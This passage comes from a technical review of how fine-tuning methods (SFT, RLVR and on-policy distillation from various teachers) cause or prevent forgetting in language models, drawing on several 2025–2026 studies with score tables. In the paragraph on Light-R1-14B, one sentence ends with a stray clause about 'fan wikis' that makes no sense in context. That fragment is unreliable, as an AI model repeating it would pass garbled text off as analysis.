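where k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and data. A smaller step shrinks the second term but leaves the first, so even tiny steps do not guarantee zero loss. A second result concerns hard tokens, meaning those to which the model gives low probability. For a fixed tolerance, the largest safe step is proportional to 1/√s, where s is the average number of hard tokens per example. Four times as many hard tokens therefore halve the safe step. This would explain why answers with written reasoning, which contain more such tokens than a label, need a lower rate.

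They also compared other remedies, all at a rate of one millionth. The table shows averages over three models with three to four billion parameters each.

| Method | MedCalc | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 53.4 | 69.2 |
| Penalty on changes to the parameters | 50.6 | 69.7 |
| Reweighting easy and hard examples | 46.9 | 69.2 |
| Less weight on hard tokens | 50.1 | 71.7 |
| Averaging tuned and untuned parameters | 19.8 | 72.7 |
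| LoRA | 18.1 | 49.0 |

Plain fine-tuning learned the task best, and only two methods kept noticeably more general ability. One was averaging, which barely learned the task. The other was Lin and colleagues' own method, which reduces the weight of hard tokens early in training and restores it as the model learns them. It gained 2.5 points of general ability and lost 3.3 on MedCalc. The comparison is probably unfair to LoRA, which usually needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning.

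Reducing the weight of hard tokens looks like the opposite of Li, Xu and colleagues' approach, which increases it. The approaches may differ because their teacher trains on the hard tokens directly, while the student sees only the teacher's probabilities, which are less extreme than a target with a single correct token.

### Distillation against a well-tuned baseline

Lin and colleagues did not test distillation, so their study does not show whether a teacher still helps once the learning rate is low. But it casts doubt on the size of the benefit in other studies. Shenfeld and colleagues tried learning rates of 5, 10 and 50 millionths for SFT and chose among the trained models by accuracy on the new task, without regard to forgetting. The *RAFT* experiments used 5 millionths throughout. Li, Xu and colleagues trained their teacher at 20 millionths and their student at 10. In all three studies,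 plain fine-tuning may have caused more forgetting than necessary.

Self-distillation preserved 11.1 points more general ability than SFT on the chemistry task, though this gap would probably shrink if SFT used a lower learning rate. The self-distilled student lost only 1.0 point compared with the untuned model, a result that does not depend on the SFT baseline. The researchers chose its learning rate from the same three values as SFT's, so self-distillation seems to tolerate rates at which SFT does serious damage. Its 4-point lead on chemistry is also unlikely to disappear, since Lin and colleagues found that lower rates at best roughly matched higher ones on the new task.

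The choice of baseline matters because reported losses differ so much. Xu and colleagues' SFT model lost 4.5 points on general tests, while *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an average loss of 33.2. A teacher that halves the loss would prevent a loss of about 2 points in the first case and 17 in the second. In the second study, one model's mathematics score rose from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the model stopped following instructions about the format of its answers.

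A fairer test would train the SFT baseline at several learning rates, including very low ones, and compare it with the distilled student at the same gain on the new task. Company documents would make this test demanding because they contain names, dates and decisions that the model has never encountered. The model assigns such tokens low probability, and Lin and colleagues' theory implies that learning many of them safely requires even smaller steps. Their experiments trained models to calculate and to classify, so they do not show whether a low rate would have let Thinking Machines' assistant learn its documents without the repair.

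## Mathematics training with larger teachers

A larger teacher should offer more than a frozen copy of the student, since it is usually better at the new subject and at most others. Xu and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested this in OPDArena, the set of experiments that produced the Qwen2.5-7B example in the first section.

The five models came from Alibaba's Qwen family and had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. All were base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Each was trained on about 50,000 mathematics problems, in a single pass. The mathematics score is the average of five tests, mostly of competition problems. The general score is the average of seven tests, covering common sense, school science, academic knowledge, instruction following, trivia, reasoning and factual questions.

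Besides SFT on written solutions and RLVR, they tested on-policy distillation with four kinds of teacher:

- a larger base model with no extra training in mathematics
- a copy of the student after SFT on the same problems
- a copy of the student after RLVR on the same problems
- an unchanged copy of the student with the written solution in its prompt

The student always started from the original base model, even when its teacher was a copy that had already learned the mathematics. The loss was reverse KL, computed over the student's 16 most probable tokens at each position.

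### Gains in mathematics and losses elsewhere

The table gives the change in points from the base model, first in mathematics and then on the seven other tests.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +9.8 / −4.5 | +14.9 / −2.9 |
| RLVR | +6.5 / +0.2 | +10.0 / +0.7 |
| Larger base teacher, Qwen2.5-14B | −1.1 / −1.4 | – |
| Larger base teacher, Qwen3-8B | −1.9 / −2.7 | +1.3 / −0.4 |
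| Larger base teacher, Qwen3-14B | −0.8 / −1.3 | +1.3 / +0.2 |
| Own copy after SFT | +2.2 / −2.7 | +8.9 / −2.2 |
| Own copy after RLVR | +6.2 / −0.2 | +10.8 / 0.0 |
| Own copy with solutions in its prompt | −0.6 / −0.5 | +1.1 / 0.0 |

The Qwen3-8B base teacher scored higher than Qwen2.5-7B in mathematics (31.3 against 26.1) and on the other tests (51.4 against 49.8), but its student still finished below the student's own starting point on both. The 7B student lost less general ability with larger base teachers than with SFT, but unlike SFT, they did not improve its mathematics.

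In the main results, the general score fell in ten of the eleven pairings of a student with a larger base teacher, and the average loss across all eleven was 1.1 points. The exception was Qwen3-4B with the Qwen3-14B teacher, which gained 0.2 points on the general score and 1.3 in mathematics. With the 8B teacher, the same student's general score fell by only 0.4. Both results are best read as cases where a larger teacher did no harm, because 0.2 points on the general score corresponds to about four answers on the common-sense test.

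The student's own RLVR-trained copy was the best teacher for both models in the table. Students distilled from it kept nearly all of its mathematical gain and lost almost nothing elsewhere. But RLVR alone had already produced that result, so distillation added a second round of training without a clear benefit.

SFT ran at ten times the learning rate of the other methods. This probably exaggerates its losses, because Piskorz and colleagues found that forgetting depends strongly on the learning rate. The comparison among teachers is fairer because the distillation runs all used the same rate.

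### Changes in predictions inside and outside mathematics

Xu and colleagues also measured how far training moved each model's predictions. They compared the trained model's next-token probabilities with the base model's on a fixed set of partial texts drawn from all twelve tests. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergence of each of two lists of probabilities from their midpoint. For the probabilities (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) and (0.70, 0.25, 0.05), the midpoint is (0.60, 0.275, 0.125) and the divergence is 0.034.

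They then defined a ratio, ρ:

ρ = change in predictions on the other tests / change in predictions on the mathematics tests

A low ρ means that training mostly changed the model's behaviour in mathematics. The table gives the changes for Qwen2.5-7B, multiplied by 100, so the example above would appear as 3.4.

| Training | Change in mathematics | Change elsewhere | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 7.70 | 2.63 | 0.34 |
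| RLVR | 4.06 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Larger base teacher, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.48 | 0.54 | 1.14 |
| Larger base teacher, Qwen3-8B | 0.61 | 1.00 | 1.65 |
| Larger base teacher, Qwen3-14B | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Own copy after SFT | 7.08 | 1.94 | 0.27 |
| Own copy after RLVR | 4.22 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Own copy with solutions in its prompt | 4.59 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

Larger base teachers barely changed the student's predictions in mathematics, but they changed its predictions elsewhere by about as much or more. Across the eight rows, points lost on the other tests have a correlation of about 0.9 with the change in predictions on those tests, and about 0.4 with the change in mathematics. The pattern also held across many versions of each model saved during training, and the link between forgetting and changed predictions outside mathematics was strongest in the larger models.

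Part of the reason is that the outside measure uses the same tests as the forgetting score. A model whose predictions on trivia questions have not changed will give the same answers to them. *TMS* (2026) shows that, for answers scored from 0 to 1, a test's average score can change by at most the average over prompts of √(2 · KL), where KL compares the tuned and original models' answers to that test's own prompts. If the KL is 0.005 on every prompt, the score can change by at most 10 points, and at 0.02 by at most 20. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a similar limit for reinforcement learning and notes that a penalty computed on the current task prevents forgetting only if the old data resemble the new.

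A small change in mathematics does not imply such a limit. In the toy model from the first section, for example, the response to x₂ drifted although x₂ was 0 in every training example.

The ratio ρ alone doesn't predict how much a model forgets. SFT has a lower ρ than any of the larger base teachers, but it did the most damage outside mathematics because it changed the 7B model's predictions so much overall. ρ measures how far the other predictions move for each unit of movement in the mathematical ones. At the Qwen3-8B teacher's ratio of 1.65, moving the student's mathematical predictions as far as RLVR did would move the others by 6.7, more than twice as far as SFT moved them, though the ratio might not hold over so long a run.

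### Why RLVR stays close to the starting model

In *RL's Razor* (ICLR 2026), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) had instead found that the KL divergence on the new task was enough to predict forgetting.

"RL's Razor" compares SFT and RLVR on a 3B Qwen model fine-tuned for mathematics, science questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for each method. At the same score on the new task, RLVR kept more of the model's other abilities. To explain this, the paper also studies a small network trained to sort handwritten digits into odd and even and to recognise pictures of clothing. After further training on the digits alone, the KL divergence between the original and tuned networks on the digits explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. The size of the parameter changes explained 34% to 58%, depending on the measure. For the language models, KL on the new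 task explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

The digit task shows why RLVR tends to move a model less than SFT does. Any even digit counts as a correct answer to a picture of a 4. Suppose the model gives "4" a probability of 0.4, "0" a probability of 0.2, and odd digits the remaining 0.4. The nearest model that is always right drops the odd digits and keeps the rest in proportion, giving 0.67 and 0.33. Its KL divergence from the original, averaged over the new model's probabilities, is 0.51. SFT with every even digit labelled "0" also produces a model that is always right, but its divergence is 1.61. RLVR ends near the closer solution because it can only reinforce answers that the model already gives.

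To check that closeness was responsible, not reinforcement learning itself, the researchers computed the closest perfect labels for each picture and used them for SFT. The resulting network forgot less than the one trained with RLVR. SFT on the outputs of an RLVR-trained model also matched RLVR's balance of learning and forgetting. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that a student can gain good retention from an RLVR-trained copy of itself.

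Larger base teachers do not fit the rule that forgetting rises with the change in a student's mathematical predictions. In the table above, RLVR changed those predictions by 4.06 without lowering the student's scores elsewhere, while the Qwen3-8B teacher changed them by only 0.61 and lowered scores elsewhere by 2.7 points. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal compared methods in which change in mathematics and change elsewhere tended to grow together, and they did not test a teacher with different pretraining.

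In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) tested the rule on documents, where it also held poorly. They fine-tuned two instruction-tuned models on synthetic news and on biomedical texts. For news, KL on the training text correlated positively with forgetting on IFEval and a mathematics test, at 0.22 to 0.54. For biomedical texts, three of the four correlations were negative. Each correlation covers only a handful of fine-tuning methods, so this evidence is weak, but it gives little reason to rely on change inside the training domain alone to predict forgetting.

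### What a larger teacher adds

To test their suspicion that larger base teachers do harm through habits unrelated to mathematics, Xu and colleagues split a teacher's difference from the student into two parts. For any next token,

ln(q_m / p₀) = ln(q_base / p₀) + ln(q_m / q_base)

Here p₀ is the probability under the student's base model, q_base is the probability under the larger base model, and q_m is the probability under that larger model after mathematics training. The term ln(q_base / p₀) comes from differences in pretraining, and ln(q_m / q_base) measures the change from mathematics training.

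The researchers could then build a teacher that contained only what mathematical training had added. They multiplied the student's base probabilities by q_m / q_base and rescaled them to add up to 1. Suppose the student's base gives three tokens probabilities of (0.50, 0.30, 0.20), the larger base gives them (0.70, 0.25, 0.05), and mathematical training changes the latter to (0.80, 0.15, 0.05). The ratios are 1.14, 0.60 and 1.00, and the constructed teacher gives about (0.60, 0.19, 0.21). The full teacher would push the third token down from 0.20 to 0.05 only because the two models had different pretraining, while the constructed teacher leaves it almost unchanged at 0.21.

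The researchers compared five teachers, which they labelled A to E. Qwen2.5-7B was the teacher for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and Qwen3-8B was the teacher for Qwen3-4B. The table gives changes from the base student, first in mathematics and then on the other tests.

| Teacher | Qwen2.5-1.5B student | Qwen3-4B student | ρ, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: larger base model | +0.8 / −0.4 | +1.0 / +0.3 | 0.64 |
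| B: larger model after SFT | −10.8 / −0.7 | +1.9 / −1.9 | 0.22 |
| C: only what SFT added | −8.7 / +0.4 | +2.0 / −0.9 | 0.16 |
| D: larger model after RLVR | +5.2 / +0.8 | +12.5 / −0.2 | 0.14 |
| E: only what RLVR added | +5.3 / +0.6 | +14.7 / −0.2 | 0.14 |

The same 8B model added one point as a teacher before RLVR on mathematics and 12.5 points after it, with almost no loss elsewhere. A larger teacher can therefore work well if its training on the task leaves its other behaviour alone. Among teachers with this training, the larger one also helped more. In a further test, a Qwen3-1.7B student gained 4.0 points in mathematics from an RLVR-trained 4B teacher and 6.5 from an 8B one, and kept its general ability with both.

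The larger model's pretraining contributed little to these gains. Without it, the 4B student scored 2.2 points higher in mathematics, and its general score hardly changed. With SFT-trained teachers, the pretraining differences lowered the student's score on the other tests by about one point in both pairs, and the 4B student still lost 0.9 points without them. Xu and colleagues attribute this remaining loss to response habits that the teacher learned from the written solutions.

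The larger RLVR-trained teacher did slightly better in mathematics than the student's own RLVR-trained copy for the 4B student (12.5 against 10.8) and slightly worse for the 1.5B student (5.2 against 6.1). Neither comparison is exact, because the A to E results come from step 120 of training and the others from step 780. General scores can also fall over that time, as when Qwen3-4B with the larger base teacher went from 0.3 points above its starting score at step 120 to 0.4 below it at the end. The researchers don't report repeating the A to E training with a second random seed.

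A larger teacher trained with RLVR is not always the best choice. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, a 4B teacher of this kind, paired with a 1.7B student, had the highest score of the teachers but was the least effective.

### Opening words and other habits

Students of SFT-trained teachers acquired a larger share of their teachers' forgetting than of their gains in mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B gained 2.2 points in mathematics from its SFT-trained copy, about a fifth of the copy's own gain, but lost 2.7 points in general performance, compared with the copy's 4.5. Distillation closed only 40% of the gap between the student's and teacher's predictions in mathematics, but 83% on the other tests. With the RLVR-trained copy, it closed 99% in mathematics and 76% on the other tests. Qwen3-8B was an exception in mathematics, closing 92% of the prediction gap with its SFT-trained copy, but its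 general loss was larger than the copy's (4.1 points against 2.8).

In on-policy distillation, the teacher corrects only text that the student writes, and students rarely wrote the way the SFT-trained teachers did. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B typically gave each token a probability of about 35% in answers from its SFT-trained copy, compared with 79% in answers from its RLVR-trained copy. Much of what the SFT-trained copy had learned therefore applied to text that the student seldom produced.

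For example, 99.5% of the written solutions in the training set begin with "Okay" or "Alright". After SFT on these solutions, both teachers the researchers examined began every one of 256 answers that way, while the RLVR-trained teachers never did. The base student almost never opens with those words, so they fell outside the 16 tokens on which the loss compared the models. The loss therefore made the student's usual opening words less likely without making the teacher's more likely.

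Xu and colleagues then retrained all five students without the loss at the first position of each answer. Mathematics scores rose by 3.4 points on average: four models gained 3.4 to 6.1 points, and Qwen3-8B dropped 0.7. General scores changed by at most half a point. So a habit of phrasing blocked some of the mathematical learning, but that habit did not cause the forgetting.

Reverse KL may have made the problem worse, because it does little to teach a student words it doesn't already use. Xu and colleagues did not try forward KL, which might have moved the student toward both the teacher's openings and its mathematics.

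### Harder problems than those in training

The OPDArena student models had little skill in competition mathematics to lose. Qwen2.5-7B started at 5% on the 2025 AIME, an American contest for school students. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) began with a Qwen3-8B model that scored about 66% on the same contest, and trained it partly on much easier problems.

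They made three copies of the model and trained each with RLVR on a different set of problems, from school word problems to competition questions. Each copy then taught a fresh Qwen3-8B student. On the easier tests, the students reached 97% of their teachers' scores. On three competition tests, the students fell an average of 8.6 points below their starting model. The teachers had fallen 11.4 points, so the students forgot less, though still a good deal.

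A stronger teacher only partly solved the problem. Qwen3-32B was better than the student on most of the tests, including the competition ones, yet its students finished 3.0 points below their starting point on the competition problems. The researchers then replaced a tenth of the school word problems with problems from OpenR1, the collection that Xu and colleagues also used. With the same 32B teacher, the student now beat its starting point on all five tests. (For the AIME problems, this last experiment counts a problem as solved if any of eight attempts is right, which is more generous than the averages in the other experiments.)

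These results concern harder problems in the same subject rather than trivia or instruction following, but they point to the same weakness. The student learns a teacher's skill at hard problems only if the training text requires that skill. Distillation from a teacher four times the student's size did not transfer it until a small amount of broader text was added.

Mixing in prompts from another subject also helped. Wang, Zhou and colleagues trained a student on school mathematics with an RLVR-trained teacher, and added coding prompts for which the teacher was the original Qwen3-8B. The coding prompts raised five of eight scores outside the training problems, including the 2025 AIME score by 6.7 points, and lowered the score on the school problems by 0.2 points. Marek and colleagues used the same method with general text, as did Thinking Machines.

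One student learned mathematics and how to handle long documents from separate larger teachers, with mixed results. It improved by 12 points on tests of mathematics and 16 points on tests of long-document handling. On two tests that require both skills, it gained 5 points on one and lost 1 on the other, and it scored well below the better teacher on both.

### A teacher that has seen the solution

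The last kind of teacher in OPDArena, the unchanged copy with the written solution in its prompt, did almost no damage to general ability, but it taught no mathematics to Qwen2.5-7B and very little to Qwen3-4B. When nothing in the prompt separated the solution from the student's answer, the Qwen2.5-7B teacher gave a 24% probability to stopping before the first word. Its student learned to write empty answers and scored 8.6% in mathematics. Adding a line to mark where the new answer began raised the score to 25.5%, still just under the untrained model's 26.1%.

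In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found much more learning with this kind of teacher, but also more forgetting. After training on mathematics, their model's AIME score rose from 32.7 to 56.4, compared with 44.7 after RLVR. Its score fell from 62.9 to 58.7 on graduate-level science questions and from 81.6 to 74.5 on logic puzzles, while the RLVR model lost less than a point on either. The average loss over all eight tests outside mathematics was only 0.9 points, about the same as Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues had found for their self-distilled students, so a small average loss can hide large drops on particular tests.

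Scores improved on tests very similar to the training material and on most of the very different ones. The largest drops were on tests in between, which were similar enough for the training to affect them but not similar enough to benefit from it.

Losses also built up over successive subjects. Wang, Zhao and colleagues trained the model on mathematics, then science, tool use and coding. By the end, its mathematics score had fallen back from 56.4 to 34.4, and its tool-use score was 9.9, down from 48.9 before any training. A version whose teacher quickly followed the student fell to near zero after the third subject. The RLVR model finished above its starting point in every category.

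Their explanation extends *RL's Razor*. RLVR rewards any correct answer, so the model can settle on the correct answers nearest to what it already writes. A teacher that has seen one solution favours that solution's steps and layout, even when many others would be equally right. Although the student writes the text, the teacher sets the target at each token. The researchers prove that this target is never closer to the original model than the nearest distribution with the same success rate. Moving the parameters halfway back to their starting values after mathematics training recovered most of the loss on the science questions but gave up some of the mathematical gain.

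### One subject and one family of models

Every model in OPDArena came from the Qwen family and trained on mathematics, where a program can check the answers. RLVR needs such a check, so a developer working with contracts or medical notes may have no way to make the kind of teacher that worked best. The main results average two training runs, and three of the seven general tests have fewer than 300 questions. The gap between SFT and the RLVR-trained copy is too large to be chance, but differences of less than about a point are too small to be a basis for choosing between teachers. It is also unclear from these pairings how much of the harm from larger base teachers comes from their not sharing the student's pretraining.

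OPDArena's choice of base models may matter more than any of this. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that fine-tuning does the most harm to what a model learned last. Instruction tuning had raised Qwen2.5-7B's IFEval score from 57.2 to 80.7, and fine-tuning on news then lowered it to 65.8. The model's mathematics score rose from 27.4 to 49.9, then fell to 24.5. Scores that instruction tuning had barely changed mostly changed little after fine-tuning. OPDArena's students had not yet acquired these skills, so a developer who trains an instruction-tuned model on mathematics could see much larger losses than the one to three points that most of the larger base teachers caused in OPDArena.

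## Teachers that share the student's base model and teachers that do not

OPDArena's larger base teachers differed from their students in both size and pretraining, so it was unclear which difference caused the harm. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* mainly examines the difference in pretraining. It calls a teacher and student same-origin when both come from the same saved model, typically because a developer copied the student and gave the copy further reinforcement learning. Any other pair is cross-origin. The terms come from *MOPD* (2026), a method for distilling several specialist teachers into one student.

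Most of the experiments used two students, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning Qwen mathematics models on answers from its much larger R1 model. The 1.5B student had two same-origin teachers, both copies of it with further reinforcement learning. JustRL-1.5B was trained on mathematics and Nemotron-1.5B on several subjects. The 1.5B student's cross-origin teacher was Polaris-7B, a mathematics-trained copy of the 7B student that also served as the 7B student's same-origin teacher. The 7B student's cross-origin teacher was Light-R1-14B. In every run, the student wrote four answers to each prompt and learned from the teacher through reverse KL, using at most 25,600 prompts.

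### Training on one kind of problem and testing on another

The difficulty of the training problems hardly mattered. The researchers had each teacher attempt the problems four times, then trained students on problems the teacher always solved, problems it never solved, or a random sample. All three sets gave nearly the same accuracy in mathematics. Grade-school word problems and a very hard collection each produced more than 80% of the gain from the usual mixture. This is plausible because the loss is computed on each token, so a teacher can usefully correct single steps of a solution that it cannot finish. Leaving out problems that the student already solved every time raised average accuracy by 0.4 to 0.6 points, which is small enough to be chance.

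The table gives the 1.5B student's mathematics scores after training on English mathematics prompts, or on science and instruction-following prompts without any mathematics questions. Each linked problem joins two contest questions so that solving the second requires the answer to the first. The last column gives the average score on five tests, including the three shown.

| Model | English olympiad | Chinese olympiad | Linked problems | Average |
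|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 14.2 | 11.2 | 6.0 | 8.8 |
| Taught by Nemotron, mathematics prompts | 26.5 | 17.0 | 13.6 | 15.8 |
| Taught by Nemotron, other prompts | 25.3 | 15.7 | 13.8 | 14.9 |
| Nemotron itself | 29.2 | 16.6 | 14.3 | 16.7 |
| Taught by JustRL, other prompts | 29.8 | 21.1 | 12.3 | 17.5 |
| JustRL itself | 32.6 | 23.0 | 16.3 | 19.3 |

After training on English mathematics prompts alone, the student did about as well as Nemotron on Chinese problems and on linked ones. Prompts from other subjects worked almost as well. The student that learned from JustRL without mathematics prompts still closed more than four-fifths of the gap between its starting average and JustRL's. (The paper also lists a student that JustRL taught on mathematics prompts, but its five scores match JustRL's own to the decimal. That looks like a copying error, so the table above omits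 it.)

Mathematics prompts also helped in other subjects. Both students improved on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, after training on mathematics. With same-origin teachers, they came about as close to the teacher's score as students trained on programming prompts did. With Nemotron as the teacher, mathematics prompts raised scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, to a similar level as science prompts did.

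The researchers infer that the prompts determine where the teacher corrects the student, but not which of the teacher's abilities the student can acquire. JustRL and Polaris-7B had trained only on mathematics since branching from the shared base model, so they probably improved the student's programming by passing on a better general way of working through problems. It is less clear that facts would transfer this way.

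### Larger teachers with a different origin

Teachers that did not share the student's base model also raised mathematics scores, but by less than their own ability suggested. Light-R1-14B scored clearly higher in mathematics than Polaris-7B, yet the 7B student learned much less from it and gained almost nothing on linked problems. Taught by Light-R1-14B, it scored 49.7% on the 2026 AIME, whereas Polaris-7B scored 62.5% and brought the student that shared its base model close to that level. Polaris-7B was a poor match for the 1.5B student, which scored only 30.1% on the same contest after learning from it.

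On BeyondAIME, another set of hard problems, the 1.5B student's score rose from 9.6% to 13.6% with Polaris-7B as the teacher and to 17.4% with the much weaker Nemotron-1.5B. On the hardest olympiad problems, the student scored about the same with either teacher (4.7% and 4.5%).

The difference was larger outside the training subject. With a cross-origin teacher, students trained on programming prompts scored consistently higher on LiveCodeBench than those trained on mathematics prompts. When Qwen3-32B taught mathematics to an 8B Qwen student, the student improved on English, Chinese and linked problems, but its programming score barely changed. OPDArena's high values of ρ for larger base teachers suggest that such training can change a student's predictions in other subjects even when it does not improve them.

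Light-R1-14B did improve the 14B model from which it descends, with gains in English, Chinese and linked mathematics and in programming. The student also outscored Light-R1-14B on linked problems, so a teacher's score does not always limit its student's, although it seemed to on the fan wikis. None of these comparisons includes SFT, so they rank teachers but do not show how much forgetting a teacher prevents.

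### Teachers with weaknesses in other subjects

Broad transfer harms the student in areas where the teacher is weaker. JustRL was weaker than the 1.5B student in science, and distilling from it lowered the student's GPQA score, whether the prompts were about mathematics or science. A specialist teacher can therefore pass on its over-specialisation regardless of the choice of prompts.

The same problem arises when a developer combines specialist teachers. In one experiment, JustRL taught the student on mathematics prompts and Nemotron on science and instruction-following prompts, in varying proportions. In every subject, the student's scores tended to move toward those of the teacher with more prompts, a pattern the researchers describe as a seesaw. As JustRL's share rose, scores in science, programming and instruction following fell toward JustRL's. When JustRL handled only 2 prompts in 27,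 the mathematics average was 17.4, compared with 19.1 at equal shares.

The table above suggests that having fewer mathematics prompts does not explain that last drop. JustRL's student, trained without mathematics prompts, averaged 17.5 in mathematics, while Nemotron's student, trained only on mathematics prompts, averaged 15.8. In an experiment with the 7B student, Light-R1-14B taught mathematics and Polaris-7B taught science and instruction following. Raising the share of mathematics prompts lowered the mathematics scores on all four tests. The extra prompts came from the cross-origin teacher, Light-R1-14B, and displaced those from the same-origin teacher, Polaris-7B, which was itself strong in mathematics.

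Chen, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for General Capability Recovery with Domain Preservation*, used two teachers that shared the student's base model to counter over-specialisation. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on role-play dialogue, which lowered its average on nine general tests from 53.4 to 30.9. The original model then taught the fine-tuned model on public general prompts, while a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model taught it on role-play prompts. This raised the general average to 43.8 and slightly improved the role-play score.

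The two teachers' updates mostly pointed in opposing directions and partly cancelled each other. Chen and colleagues therefore alternated them, with three general updates for every role-play update, and concentrated on the answers where teacher and student disagreed most. The general average rose to 49.1, still about four points below the original. Ordinary two-teacher training did worse on one measure in a second experiment, leaving an 8B model's IFEval score at 48.1 after fine-tuning on medical questions had cut it from 84.7 to 49.0. A general teacher may therefore not restore what fine-tuning removed, even when it shares the student's base model.

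Balancing the teachers is also harder than choosing how many prompts each one gets. *Open-MOPD* (2026) points out that the loss adds up over tokens, so a subject with long answers gets more weight in training than its share of the prompts.

### Compatible habits

*Every Coin Has Two Sides* attributes the effect of origin to how similarly the two models behave. The researchers compared the student's 16 most probable tokens with the teacher's at each position in an answer. Same-origin pairs had more tokens in common at the start of training, and their overlap rose markedly during training, while the overlap for cross-origin pairs stayed flat or fell.

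The overlap measure comes from Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. They argue that on-policy distillation needs a teacher that reasons in a way compatible with the student and has something new to teach. To test the first condition, they gave a 1.7B Qwen base model two 4B teachers with similar mathematics scores: a base model they had trained with RLVR, and Alibaba's finished Qwen3-4B. The student learned more from the RLVR-trained teacher, which overlapped more with the student at the start. The teachers were the same size and neither came from the student's base model, so the result is evidence that compatibility itself matters.

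For the second condition, the student was DeepSeek's 1.5B model. DeepSeek's 7B model scored higher than the student, but distilling from it produced almost no improvement. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, a copy of that 7B model with further reinforcement learning, produced much larger gains. Both 7B teachers are cross-origin by the definition above, but only Skywork's had learned something after DeepSeek's fine-tuning, which had given the 1.5B and 7B models much the same behaviour.

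Li, Zuo and colleagues checked this by using JustRL-1.5B as the student and its own earlier version, the DeepSeek 1.5B model, as the teacher. JustRL lost nearly everything that reinforcement learning had added. It fell to the same level with the DeepSeek 7B model as the teacher, although that teacher scored slightly higher than JustRL had before distillation. In this case the two teachers' shared training mattered far more than their difference in size.

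Cross-origin teachers may not fail only because they are too different from the student. When the DeepSeek 7B model taught the 1.5B student, the initial loss was much smaller than with JustRL as the teacher, which suggests that the 7B model had little to correct. Low overlap during training can therefore occur when a teacher is too different or when it has little to correct, and a developer would need to know which problem applies.

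Fine-tuning the student on the teacher's answers before distillation can partly reduce the problem of incompatible habits. Li, Zuo and colleagues first fine-tuned the 1.7B student on 200,000 answers written by the finished Qwen3-4B, then continued with on-policy distillation from the same teacher. This beat on-policy distillation alone throughout training. They tested only mathematics, though, and fine-tuning on that many answers in one subject could cause the forgetting that the teacher is supposed to prevent.

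*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* gives a different explanation for why its strongest teacher, the 4B model trained with reinforcement learning, did not help the same 1.7B student, which stayed near 2% on the 2025 AIME. That teacher rated the student's wrong answers higher than its correct ones. Li, Zuo and colleagues found that the DeepSeek 7B teacher did not have this fault, and that its ratings separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than JustRL's did. They suspect that the DeepSeek teacher's corrections at different tokens cancelled one another, but they did not test this.

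The two studies also disagree about how well a 4B teacher trained with reinforcement learning works for this student, possibly because the teachers started from different models. Li, Zuo and colleagues trained their teacher from a base model, like the student, while the teacher that failed appears to have started from the finished Qwen3-4B.

### Origin and size change together

A same-origin teacher normally has the same number of parameters as its student, because further training does not add any. The cross-origin teachers in *Every Coin Has Two Sides* were two to five times larger than their students. A student might fall short of such a teacher because the two models tend to behave differently, or because the student is too small to match it. A same-origin teacher avoids the second problem, since anything it can do is possible for a model of that size.

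Other comparisons have the same weakness. *MOPD* replaced a 30B Qwen student's mathematics teacher, which was a same-origin copy, with the stronger 235B Qwen model. The student's score on the 2026 AIME fell from 65.3% to 51.6%, while its instruction-following and programming scores, which depended on other teachers, held steady. The KL divergence between student and teacher started at about 0.19, compared with 0.04 for the same-origin teacher. When the loss was computed over 64 tokens at each position, training collapsed and the AIME score dropped to 0.4%.

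Fang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-MOPD*, taught DeepSeek's 1.5B model with three specialists at a time. Three 1.5B specialists that shared the student's base model raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 29.2% to 46.0%. Three 7B specialists raised it only to 36.5%, although the best of them scored 64.4%, compared with 56.5% for the best 1.5B specialist. Training lasted only 62 updates, so a longer run might have narrowed the difference.

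Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) give evidence about teacher size alone in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*. They used SFT to train students on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems, written by either a 72B or a 3B Qwen model. Averaged over five mathematics tests, a 0.5B Qwen student scored 16.9 with the large model's solutions and 20.4 with the small model's. A 1.5B student scored 32.2 and 33.0 respectively, while a 7B student did better with the large model's solutions, scoring 48.9 against 42.3.

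The paper's Llama students are more useful here because neither Qwen teacher shared their origin. The 1B Llama model did about two points worse with the larger teacher, while the 3B, 8B and 70B models did 0.5 to 4.3 points better. Teacher size alone therefore seems to hurt only the smallest students, and only slightly. Both 3B students did at least as well with the larger teacher, although the paper puts the limit for this effect at 3 billion parameters.

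The kind of reasoning in the text had a larger effect. Two 32B models wrote the solutions, one at length and one briefly. The 1.5B Qwen student scored 27.0 with the long solutions and 34.2 with the short ones, while the 32B student did better with the long ones (73.0 against 59.3). The tokens whose rank changed most after training were often stylistic, such as "wait" and "but", as with the opening "Okay" in OPDArena. A 3B student scored 45.9 with a mixture of one long solution to every four short ones, which was better than with either kind alone (40.3 and 43.4). These averages include a contest of 30 problems with one attempt at each, so differences of a point or two mean little. The study also used no on-policy training and tested nothing outside mathematics.

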